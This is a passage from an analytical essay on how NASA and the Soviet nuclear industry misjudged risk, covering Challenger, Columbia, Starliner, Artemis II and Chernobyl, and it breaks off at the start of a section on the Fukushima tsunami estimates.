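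NASA replied in a February 1985 document that these were uncrewed rockets, whereas on a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA explained that crewed programmes relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probability. Feynman observed that the same passage appealed to the history of crewed flight, so NASA was using the statistics that suited it. The engineers, whose judgement was supposed to replace statistics, put the risk at 1 in 100. NASA was right that people build crewed rockets with more care, which might justify dividing the risk by two or three, but getting from 1 in 50 for uncrewed rockets to NASA's 1 in 100,000 requires dividing it by 2,000.

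Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure and did not choose between them. NASA may have wanted to assure the government that it was perfect in order to secure funding, or the managers may have sincerely believed the number because they hardly communicated with their engineers. The Air Force's complaint supports the first explanation, at least for the plutonium studies. But those studies did not determine whether a shuttle flew. NASA approved each launch in a series of readiness reviews, where it weighed the problems found on earlier flights and used almost no probabilities.

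### How NASA came to accept burned seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cases, and the joints that workers assembled at the launch site were called field joints. The rim of one case fitted into a slot in the next, and two thin rubber O-rings sealed the gap, the second as a backup to the first. Putty was meant to keep the burning gas away from the rubber. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

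The Rogers Commission traced what happened when it did.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| September 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened slightly when it should have closed | Thiokol discounted the result; Marshall engineers objected in memos until 1979, but the design stayed |
| November 1980 | Nobody could verify that the backup ring would seal above 40 per cent of maximum pressure | NASA still classed the joint as having a backup ("Criticality 1R") |
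| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Marshall did not report it to the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | New tests convinced Marshall that the backup might not work | Marshall reclassified the joint as having no backup ("Criticality 1"); NASA headquarters waived the rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Gas burned two primary rings on one flight | Marshall recorded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches" |
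| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot passed the primary ring in two field joints and heat reached a backup ring | Thiokol told reviewers that it could happen again and was acceptable |
| July 1985 | Engineers found that gas had got past a primary ring in a nozzle joint and burned the backup | Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

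None of these decisions looked reckless at the time. Michael Weeks signed the 1983 waiver at headquarters a week before a launch. Two other officials told the commission that NASA had approved it so that the shuttle could fly, but Weeks denied this. He said the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Several managers continued to believe the backup ring would work unless a joint's parts fit unusually badly. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still used the old classification long after the change.

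The calculation used to justify accepting O-ring damage in 1984 left a slim margin. Thiokol estimated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Feynman found that the formula used to predict erosion came from a curve fitted to data from a similar material. Some of the measurements were twice the curve's value and others half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising.

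Officials later cited a "safety factor of three", because the burn on the January 1985 flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Engineers would call the bridge a failed design, since the beam was not supposed to crack.

The leak test done before each flight may have made the damage worse. Technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks, and in early 1984 NASA raised the standard pressure from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch to make the test more reliable. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol came to suspect that the air was blowing holes in the putty, through which a concentrated jet of hot gas could reach the ring. The commission's flight-by-flight table is consistent with their suspicion. One of the first nine flights is known to have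 had heat, soot or burn marks on a field joint's rings, compared with six of the next fifteen.

NASA's deputy administrator ordered a review of the seals in April 1984, but Thiokol did not deliver its final response until August 1985. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had asked for a dedicated team to fix the joint. Without one, he warned in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". By then NASA and Thiokol were working on a new design, but nobody in management proposed grounding the shuttle until it was ready.

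### The evening of 27 January 1986

*Challenger* was due to launch on the morning of 28 January after an unusually cold night in Florida. The lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and the commission later put the temperature at this launch at 31°F (−1°C). Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Boisjoly feared that a ring would move too slowly to close the gap as the joint opened in the first fraction of a second. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

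The Rogers Commission reconstructed the evening before the launch from testimony. Thiokol's staff raised their concern with managers at Marshall in a telephone conference at 5.45 p.m. In a second conference, which began at 8.45 p.m., Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, rejected the reasoning, and people on the call remembered him complaining that on this basis NASA could not launch until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

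Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again against launching, using sketches and photographs, and gave up when nobody responded. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers in the room then decided in favour of launching, and Thiokol told NASA. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in support of the launch at any point.

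When NASA officials pressed Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. The participants argued over two flights. Soot had passed the rings at 53°F on one and at 75°F (24°C) on the other, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. Including the undamaged flights would have made the engineers' case much stronger, and everyone on the call worked for an organisation that held the data. Of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, all four launched below 65°F (18°C) had heat, soot or burn marks on a field joint, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. Among the 15 flights that had undergone the high-pressure leak test, including all four cold ones, the chance is still only about 1 in 90. Picking the dividing line after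 seeing the data makes the pattern look stronger than it is, but the evidence was still enough to justify waiting for a warmer day.

Normally, a contractor had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always been in that position with Marshall, but that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said they "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He noticed the change only some days later. Feynman, questioning Boisjoly, showed how unreasonable the new standard was. Only one joint failed the next morning, so an engineer who had proved that the cold would make every joint fail would have been wrong.

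The warning also did not reach the people in charge of the launch. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, had suggested alerting the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at the Johnson Space Center. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the commission that he had decided not to. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that Thiokol was worried and passed nothing on. He testified that the "reporting chain" had not required him to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. That night, Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, did not know about the engineers' objections, the constraint that Marshall had imposed in July or its six waivers. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known everything.

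### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan reported that managers had followed the safety rules. She had begun studying *Challenger* as a case of corporate misconduct, expecting to find that managers under pressure had broken the rules, as much of the press had concluded. A waiver, for example, was NASA's formal procedure for assessing a risk and recording why it was acceptable, though to outsiders it sounded like a decision to ignore a requirement.

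Vaughan instead called this the normalization of deviance, a repeating sequence. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, treated it as a danger, investigated it, and argued that the joint could tolerate that much. The review board accepted the argument and the shuttle flew safely. The next time, the same damage was within experience, and only something worse would count as a new signal. The standard moved from no contact with hot gas, to some burning of the first ring, to burning of the first ring with soot beyond it. The signals were also easy to discount at the time, because several flights without damage often followed a flight with it.

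Vaughan gave two further reasons why nobody broke the sequence, and summed up their result as "conformity, not deviance". The first was that NASA's staff had absorbed the demands of schedule and cost so thoroughly that flying with known flaws felt like ordinary engineering. As a result, they expected anyone who wanted to stop a launch to have hard data. The second was structural secrecy, in which each layer of review received a shorter summary than the one below, so the doubts were lost but the conclusion that the risk was acceptable remained.

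Feynman found the same drift in the main engines, which had nothing to do with the accident. NASA had borrowed an aviation rule that required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the period it wanted to certify. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which it had found the earliest crack, which eliminated the safety factor of two. Some people then argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, although the aviation authorities counted any crack. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds.

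Standards for the shuttle's flight software had not slipped. A separate group tested every change as a suspicious customer would, and the programmers treated each error it found as serious. Feynman rated this work "of the highest quality", though he noted that managers had recently suggested cutting it back. The software group had the same agency, budget and launch schedule, so those pressures alone do not explain why standards slipped elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because programmers can repeat a flight in a simulator as often as they like, but no ground test could reproduce every condition in a booster joint.

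Many people have found Vaughan's account too kind. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell their superiors. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-ring problem and that the record of the readiness reviews would prove it, but the commission found that the papers for *Challenger*'s last flight did not mention the problem. Mulloy had also imposed the 1985 launch constraint and waived it himself. Because he could grant his own exceptions, having followed procedure is a weak defence. Jones thinks Vaughan overlooked the possibility that the rules themselves were unsatisfactory. Boisjoly respected management's right to decide, but believed that NASA's displeasure had pushed his employer into changing its answer.

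Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the portrayal of that evening was "at best" misleading. Some evidence does suggest that he and his colleagues believed the launch was safe. Hardy said on an open line that he would not overrule Thiokol, and he would have had no reason to give the contractor that veto if he had known he was gambling. Records from 1985 also show that Marshall's managers thought they had ample margin. Sincerity does not excuse their silence towards Aldrich and Moore, who could have judged the matter for themselves. The two underestimates at NASA probably had different causes. The managers who approved the flights seem to have trusted the O-rings, while the booster figures in the plutonium studies look more as if they were chosen to suit the sponsor.

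According to Jones, Vaughan later argued that blaming a few middle managers had been convenient. NASA could replace them, repair the joint and carry on, and the public did not have to consider whether senior administrators had promised a safe and economical vehicle that nobody could build.

### What the risk turned out to be

Near the end of the programme, NASA calculated how risky the shuttle had been at each stage. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied the agency's latest risk model, which included lessons from 30 years of flying, to the shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. Her result for the first flight was a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

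By this reckoning, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about eight times too low, and the chance of completing 24 flights without losing a shuttle was only about 12 per cent. Hamlin's model benefits from hindsight because it gives due weight to the two failures that destroyed shuttles. Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that, just before *Challenger*'s last launch, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown. If the true risk was around 1 in 10, a good analysis in January 1986 would have produced a figure near 1 in 50, which is still 2,000 times management's estimate.

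NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39 per cent. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It came down in steps, mainly after the two accidents. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the redesign after *Challenger* reduced it by about 40 per cent. The risk rose in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam in response to a federal directive. More foam then broke off and struck the shuttle, which raised the total risk by about 80 per cent.

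### Columbia

After *Challenger*, NASA created a safety office that reported directly to its administrator and resumed calculating probabilities. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that an outside company put the risk at 1 in 78 soon after the accident and later lowered its estimate to 1 in 248 to reflect improvements. These estimates were far more realistic than 1 in 100,000, but still too low. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that by the 87th flight the true risk was about three times what a detailed analysis would have shown.

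On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off, a piece of foam the size of a suitcase broke away from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. It made a hole in the heat-resistant panels along the wing's front edge. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and destroyed it, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found a history much like that of the O-rings. NASA's specifications prohibited the tank from shedding any debris that could damage the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which there were pictures. Engineers at first regarded foam strikes as dangerous, but after years of repairing the dents they came to treat the strikes as a maintenance job. Three months before *Columbia*'s launch, a large piece of foam from the same part of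 the tank dented a booster, and NASA's managers kept flying while the staff looked into it.

While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, perhaps from military satellites or telescopes. Managers cancelled or ignored the requests. The engineers had to estimate the damage with a program tested only on debris several hundred times smaller. The board concluded that managers had again asked engineers to prove that the situation was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. Some managers doubted that foam could seriously damage the wing panels. During the investigation, researchers fired a similar piece of foam at a real panel and made a hole about 16 inches (40 centimetres) across.

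Schedule pressure had also returned. NASA had promised Congress and the White House that it would finish a core section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to that date. The board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam. It found that the programmes still funded the safety staff who were supposed to check them, and that one manager was responsible for safety, cost and schedule. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control the safety requirements and grant any waivers, and cited the US Navy's submarine safety programme as a better model.

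Vaughan advised the Columbia board and contributed to its report, so the board's agreement with her is not fully independent support for her theory. But she had published the theory seven years earlier, and the Columbia accident followed the same course as Challenger with different people, a different part of the shuttle and no cold weather. This repetition is hard to explain by the character of a few managers in 1986.

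### Starliner

NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 and paid two companies, SpaceX and Boeing, to develop capsules to carry astronauts to the space station. Jones notes that in 2018 congressional auditors found that NASA had not separated responsibility for safety from responsibility for cost and schedule in this programme, 15 years after the board recommended doing so.

Boeing's Starliner took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. Thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and for a time it could not fully control its movement. Boeing argued that its tests showed the capsule was safe enough to bring the crew home. NASA's engineers could not agree on how the thrusters would behave, and in August the agency decided to send Starliner back empty. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, referred to the two lost shuttles when he announced the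 decision. The capsule landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule after nine months in space.

This decision reversed the burden of proof from January 1986. Boeing wanted to proceed and had to show that doing so was safe. When it couldn't, NASA took the cautious course. An available alternative made this easier, though using it embarrassed Boeing and disrupted the station's schedule for months.

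NASA's record before the launch was worse. In February 2026 it published an investigation of more than 300 pages and classed Starliner's crewed test flight as a Type A mishap, the category that includes the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, as Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) reported. The category is broad, and nobody was hurt on this flight. NASA applied it because of the temporary loss of control and the cost, according to ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA* (2026). The investigators found failed hardware, gaps in qualification testing, leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) stresses that they blamed NASA's own leadership and culture as well as the equipment. NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, accepted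 this, saying that although Boeing had built Starliner, "NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space", as quoted in Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*. Boeing said that it had made "significant cultural changes" since the flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

NASA took 20 months to classify the flight this way. But it investigated a near miss in roughly the way it had investigated fatal accidents, which the shuttle programme had failed to do with burned O-rings and falling foam.

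### The Artemis II heat shield

Artemis is NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. On its first flight, in late 2022, an Orion capsule went around the Moon without a crew. Orion's heat shield is designed to char and wear away slowly during re-entry, but pieces of the charred layer broke off in more than 100 places. NASA planned to send four people on a similar journey on Artemis II, and had already attached a shield of the same material to their capsule.

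NASA spent about two years investigating the damage to Orion's heat shield and announced its explanation in December 2024. Gas forms inside the shield material as it heats up. On Artemis I, Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose and came down again, and during this manoeuvre gas built up where the material was not porous enough to let it out. The pressure cracked the charred layer. Replacing the next mission's shield would have caused a long delay, so NASA kept it and changed the re-entry path to shorten the period in which gas could build up. It also noted that the cabin had stayed cool enough on Artemis I to protect a crew, and it chose a more porous material for later missions.

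Charles Camarda, a heat-shield specialist who had flown on the first shuttle mission after *Columbia*, became the best-known critic of this decision. He argued that NASA could not predict how the cracks would start and spread, and that it was again reasoning from a flight that had happened to end well. In January 2026, Isaacman reviewed the decision with NASA's engineers and outside experts, including Camarda, and upheld it, but Camarda was not persuaded.

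Artemis II flew round the Moon in April 2026 and its crew came home safely. One safe flight is very little evidence that the risk was low, since it would be likely even at a risk of 1 in 10. The condition of the heat shield is better evidence. After its first inspections, NASA reported that much less of the charred layer had broken away than on Artemis I in 2022, which supports NASA's explanation of the earlier damage.

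As with the O-rings, NASA knowingly flew people on Orion with a part, the heat shield, that had not behaved as designed. Feynman objected in 1986 that officials had acted as if they understood the O-ring erosion when they did not. This time, before the crew flew, NASA reproduced the heat shield's cracking in ground tests, changed the conditions it believed were responsible, and let its most persistent critic examine the data. It is still a matter of judgement whether NASA understood the problem well enough to risk four lives.

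### Whether NASA publishes the odds

NASA now calculates the probability of losing a crew and sometimes makes it public. In July 2005, before the first shuttle launch after *Columbia*, it put the probability at about 1 in 100, according to The New York Times' *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (2005). The engineers had given Feynman the same estimate two decades earlier. For the commercial capsules, NASA set a limit of 1 in 270 for a mission to the space station, and it estimated the risk at 1 in 295 before Starliner's crewed flight. Before Artemis II, however, NASA managers discussed the dangers with reporters but did not commit to a single number for the mission.

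They had a good reason to hesitate to publish an estimate. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) explains that new rockets have failed much more often on their early flights than risk analyses predicted, because the analyses usually describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already removed. NASA's outside safety panel also warned Congress that the real risk of the Artemis rocket and capsule could be "significantly higher" than the calculated one. Starliner's estimate of 1 in 295 shows that such a number may mean little on a first crewed flight. But a published estimate with a stated margin for unknown faults would show astronauts and legislators how far the real risk might exceed the calculated one. In 1985, it would have made it harder to describe a 1 in 50 booster risk as 1 in 100,000.

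## Chernobyl and the Soviet reactor programme

The Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine had four reactors of the RBMK type. In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at the newest, Unit 4, were testing whether a turbine could briefly keep powering the cooling pumps after its steam supply stopped. Within seconds, power ran out of control and explosions destroyed the reactor. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of acute radiation sickness in the following weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. United Nations scientists later linked some 5,000 thyroid cancers to the accident, 15 of them fatal.

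Two months before the Chernobyl accident, a Soviet minister put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. By then the reactor's designers had known for more than two years that an emergency shutdown could briefly raise its power.

### How the reactor could run away

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) is the most detailed official account of the causes. It is usually called INSAG-7, after the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, and reprints a 1991 study by a commission that Nikolai Shteynberg chaired for the Soviet safety regulator.

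In a reactor's chain reaction, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. In most reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In the RBMK, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, and the cooling water affected the chain reaction mainly by absorbing some of them. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so power rose and made more steam. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient, where "void" refers to the steam bubbles.

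Physicists measure reactivity against β, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge with a delay. The delay gives operators time to control the reactor. Once reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The designers calculated that losing all the cooling water would add about 2β at first, after which the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave an increase of 5β and no shutdown. The effect of losing water was harmless with fresh fuel but grew as the fuel aged, and the designers had chosen to keep fuel in the reactor for a long time to make the electricity cheaper.

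The control rods had a separate fault. Each of the 211 rods contained a neutron absorber, and most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber. When an operator raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity in the lower part of the core rose before the absorber reached it. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

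How much this mattered depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. Operators expressed that insertion as an equivalent number of rods, called the operating reactivity margin. Research after the accident showed that with a margin of 30 rods, the emergency stop quickly reduced reactivity. With a margin of 15, the minimum allowed, the reduction was less than β in the first six seconds. With a margin of 7, the emergency stop increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

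Just before the test, Unit 4's margin was about 8, but the operators probably did not know this. The computer that calculated the margin was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The operating manual described the margin as a means of spreading power evenly through the core and did not mention that the emergency stop depended on it.

The operators had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but the power fell almost to zero while they were preparing for it. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, and they had to withdraw nearly all the control rods to raise the power to 200 megawatts. The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. For the next 36 seconds the instruments showed nothing that required action. Then an engineer pressed the emergency stop, for reasons nobody has established. Alarms registered a surge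 in power three seconds later, and within ten seconds the fuel channels were bursting. Shteynberg's commission concluded that the emergency stop set off the accident. INSAG thought the stop was "probably a decisive contributory factor" but that the slowing of the pumps may have begun the surge.

### Leningrad, 1975

The first RBMK, at the Leningrad power station, had suffered a similar accident on 30 November 1975. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct it mostly from memoirs. An operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. As xenon built up, the shift broke the rules by restarting with almost every control rod withdrawn. Only one part of the core came back to power, and it overheated. A fuel channel burst, and staff had to remove nearly a hundred fuel assemblies. Vitalii Abakumov,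 an engineer on the shift, recalled that his colleagues wanted to meet the output plan and keep their bonuses.

The Leningrad station belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made the country's nuclear weapons. The ministry investigated the accident itself and officially blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel. Yet in May 1976 a commission it had set up recommended urgent work on the emergency shutdown system, and the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's physics, wanted an additional, faster system. Engineers added control rods and automatic controls and set the minimum margin at 15 rods, but no RBMK had the faster shutdown system until after Chernobyl.

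The Ministry of Power, which was to run Chernobyl, could not take part in the inquiry or read its papers. The day after the accident, Vitalii Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, asked to see the log in the Leningrad control room, but the director had forbidden staff to share it with employees of the other ministry. Chernobyl's operators therefore received the 15-rod rule without learning about the accident that prompted it, which may be one reason they thought the rule was meant to keep the reactor's power evenly distributed. The government approved the design of Chernobyl's second pair of reactors, which included Unit 4, the day after the accident.

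Much about the Leningrad accident is still uncertain. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies. Yusov and colleagues write that nobody warned the public, but Digges writes in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant* that people were told on radio and television to stay indoors. Digges also says that the details remain classified.

### Ignalina, 1983

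In late 1983, physicists starting up a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that the control rods added reactivity as they entered the core. Tests during the start-up of Chernobyl's Unit 4 showed the same effect that winter. In a letter of 23 December, the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency stop at reduced power might increase reactivity, and that closer study would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". Proposals followed to redesign the rods and, until then, to limit the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely.

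In February 1984 the institute that had designed the reactor told every RBMK station that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn control rods to 150. It never imposed the limit or changed the rods' design. INSAG found that people had widely assumed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The proposed limit was also badly chosen, since it would have permitted a reactivity margin of only three to five rods.

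### The source of "one in 10,000 years"

*Peace and Plenty in Pripyat* (Rylskii, 1986) appeared in the February 1986 issue of *Soviet Life*, an English-language magazine that the Soviet embassy in Washington published for American readers. Rylskii asked Vitalii Skliarov, Ukraine's minister of power and electrification, how safe it was to build nuclear plants near big cities. Skliarov replied, "The odds of a meltdown are one in 10,000 years." He cited no study and did not say whether he meant one reactor or all of them.

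The figure was probably not based on a sound calculation. Shteynberg's commission found that the designers had never worked out how reactivity behaved below half power, where the accident began, and that suitable computer models became available only shortly before 1986. Operating experience also gave reason to doubt the figure. By April 1986, fifteen RBMKs had entered service, the earliest in 1973, and in fewer than 190 reactor-years of combined operation, accidents had already damaged fuel at Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl's Unit 1 in 1982, though neither was a meltdown. If the risk had been 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in that time would have been less than 2 per cent.

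Skliarov may well have believed what he said, since the Ministry of Power had been excluded from the Leningrad inquiry. In the same article Nikolai Fomin, Chernobyl's chief engineer, said that if "the incredible" happened, automatic systems would shut down the reactor "in a matter of seconds". Two months later Fomin approved disconnecting the emergency cooling system for the test, which he is very unlikely to have done if he thought the reactor might explode.

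### Organisational causes

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building was responsible for the RBMK's design, and until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was one of its divisions. Unlike Japan's regulator, which the industry later captured, the Soviet regulator had been part of the industry from the start. Soviet rules allowed designers to depart from a safety requirement if they listed the departure and the regulator authorised it. Shteynberg's commission found that Unit 4's design had violated nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations. The designers listed none of these violations, and the regulator approved their safety report in 1975. NASA at least recorded the O-ring problem when it issued waivers, but Chernobyl officially had no violations, so nobody worked out precautions against them.

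Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2016) reports that two state inspectors at the Chernobyl station warned in 1983 that its type of reactor was dangerous and would sooner or later have a serious accident. Nobody with the power to stop the reactors acted on the warning.

The Soviet state hid the Leningrad accident on purpose, whereas nobody had intended the structural secrecy at NASA. Secrecy largely explains why Chernobyl's operators did not understand their reactor. It does not explain why the stations failed to follow up the 1984 letter, or why the designers did nothing even though they had the Leningrad findings and the Ignalina measurements. Openness would have helped most by letting people outside the ministry argue with the designers.

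Pressure to produce electricity affected both the equipment and the operators. Because RBMK stations supplied much of the power in their regions, the designers rejected the usual practice of dropping the control rods at any emergency signal. Their system reduced power gradually in most emergencies and stopped the reactor completely only if the station lost all its electricity. Bonuses and penalties encouraged staff to put the production plan before safety. The test at Chernobyl was nine hours late because the controller of the Kyiv grid wanted the electricity, and the long spell at half power contributed to the build-up of xenon.

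The Soviet Union presented nuclear power as proof of its technical achievement, but the influence of that prestige on particular decisions is harder to trace. The historian David Marples, quoted in Russian Life's *Chernobyl* (2006), writes that critics had reportedly found more than 30 design flaws before the first RBMK entered service, and that at least one official lost his job for drawing attention to them. Shteynberg's commission adds that leading designers made operators complacent by insisting that the reactor was extremely safe. The clearest evidence that reputation mattered comes from after the accident.

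### Two official explanations

On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, Vladimir Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to its director, Anatolii Aleksandrov, blaming the design of the core and the control rods. Volkov then wrote to the country's leaders. In June, Aleksandrov, whose own institute was responsible for the reactor, chaired two meetings of a government scientific council that attributed the accident almost entirely to the operators. By then the authorities had announced changes to the rods and a higher minimum margin, which would have made little sense if the design had been sound.

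At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists blamed operator error and did not mention the fault in the rods. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986) praised their "frank and open presentation" and largely accepted their account, though it warned that the account was unlikely to be correct in every detail. Nuclear Engineering International notes that Western nuclear professionals, who were trying to reassure their own public, also endorsed the emphasis on human error. Later in 1986, Western analysts could not easily reproduce the surge from the Soviet data and suggested that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

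INSAG-7 corrected much of the case against the operators.

| Point at issue | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | The rules forbade it | No such rule existed |
| Disconnecting emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval; did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the automatic stop linked to the turbines | The stop would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power; the stop might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
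| Sudden fall in power before the test | Operator error | Cause unknown, possibly faulty equipment |
| Too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but staff did not know why it was dangerous |

INSAG still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in an unfamiliar state. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, served three years in prison for his part in the accident. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) disputed the revised report's account of how the cooling water had behaved. He had an obvious interest in clearing his name, but this does not affect the evidence about the rods.

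From the two reports, it seems that many people sincerely believed the reactor was safe before the accident, though the designers had less excuse for this than the operators. The account later given in Vienna looks like deliberate misstatement, at least by those who had seen the evidence about the rods.

### Safety culture

INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in its report on the 1986 meeting. Its 1991 report on the subject, INSAG-4, defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention they deserve as an overriding priority. INSAG-7 applied the idea to designers, ministries and regulators as well as operators, and concluded that the accident had "flowed from deficient safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

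Critics object that safety culture can be used to explain any accident afterwards but cannot predict one. If investigators infer a bad culture from an accident and then use that culture to explain the accident, their reasoning is circular. INSAG's reports are open to this objection. In 1986 it accused the operators of lacking safety culture, partly for breaking certain rules. By 1992 it had learned that some of those rules did not exist, but it said the new evidence did "not diminish that charge". It also cited the disconnected emergency cooling as a sign of poor safety culture, although it believed this had played no part in the accident.

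Safety culture does not explain why the explosion happened at Chernobyl rather than at another Soviet plant. Psychologists who studied the staff found them "no better, but no worse" than those at other plants, and INSAG assumed that practices at Chernobyl were typical. A culture common to the whole industry might explain its high accident risk, but not which reactor would explode or when.

The term "safety culture" is more useful when it refers to things an outsider could check before an accident. In 1985, an inspector could have found that a known fault in the control rods had gone uncorrected for more than a year, that the operating manual did not mention it, and that no one independent of the designers had reviewed it.

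## Fukushima and the belief that Japanese reactors were safe

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, on Japan's north-eastern coast, had six reactors and belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake under the Pacific sent a tsunami over the site. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami disabled most of its emergency generators and switchgear. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. Tens of thousands of people lost their homes, and more than 20,000 evacuees had still not returned in 2026. Nearly three years before the accident, a calculation commissioned by TEPCO had shown that a tsunami could flood the reactor buildings.

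### The tsunami estimates

Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the plant's reference level, which is slightly below average sea level. The seawater cooling pumps stood at 4 metres. A tsunami of more than 10 metres could therefore reach the buildings that housed the emergency power equipment.

| Date | Basis of the figure | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile, the highest that the designers knew of | 3.1 m |
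| February 2002 | A method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
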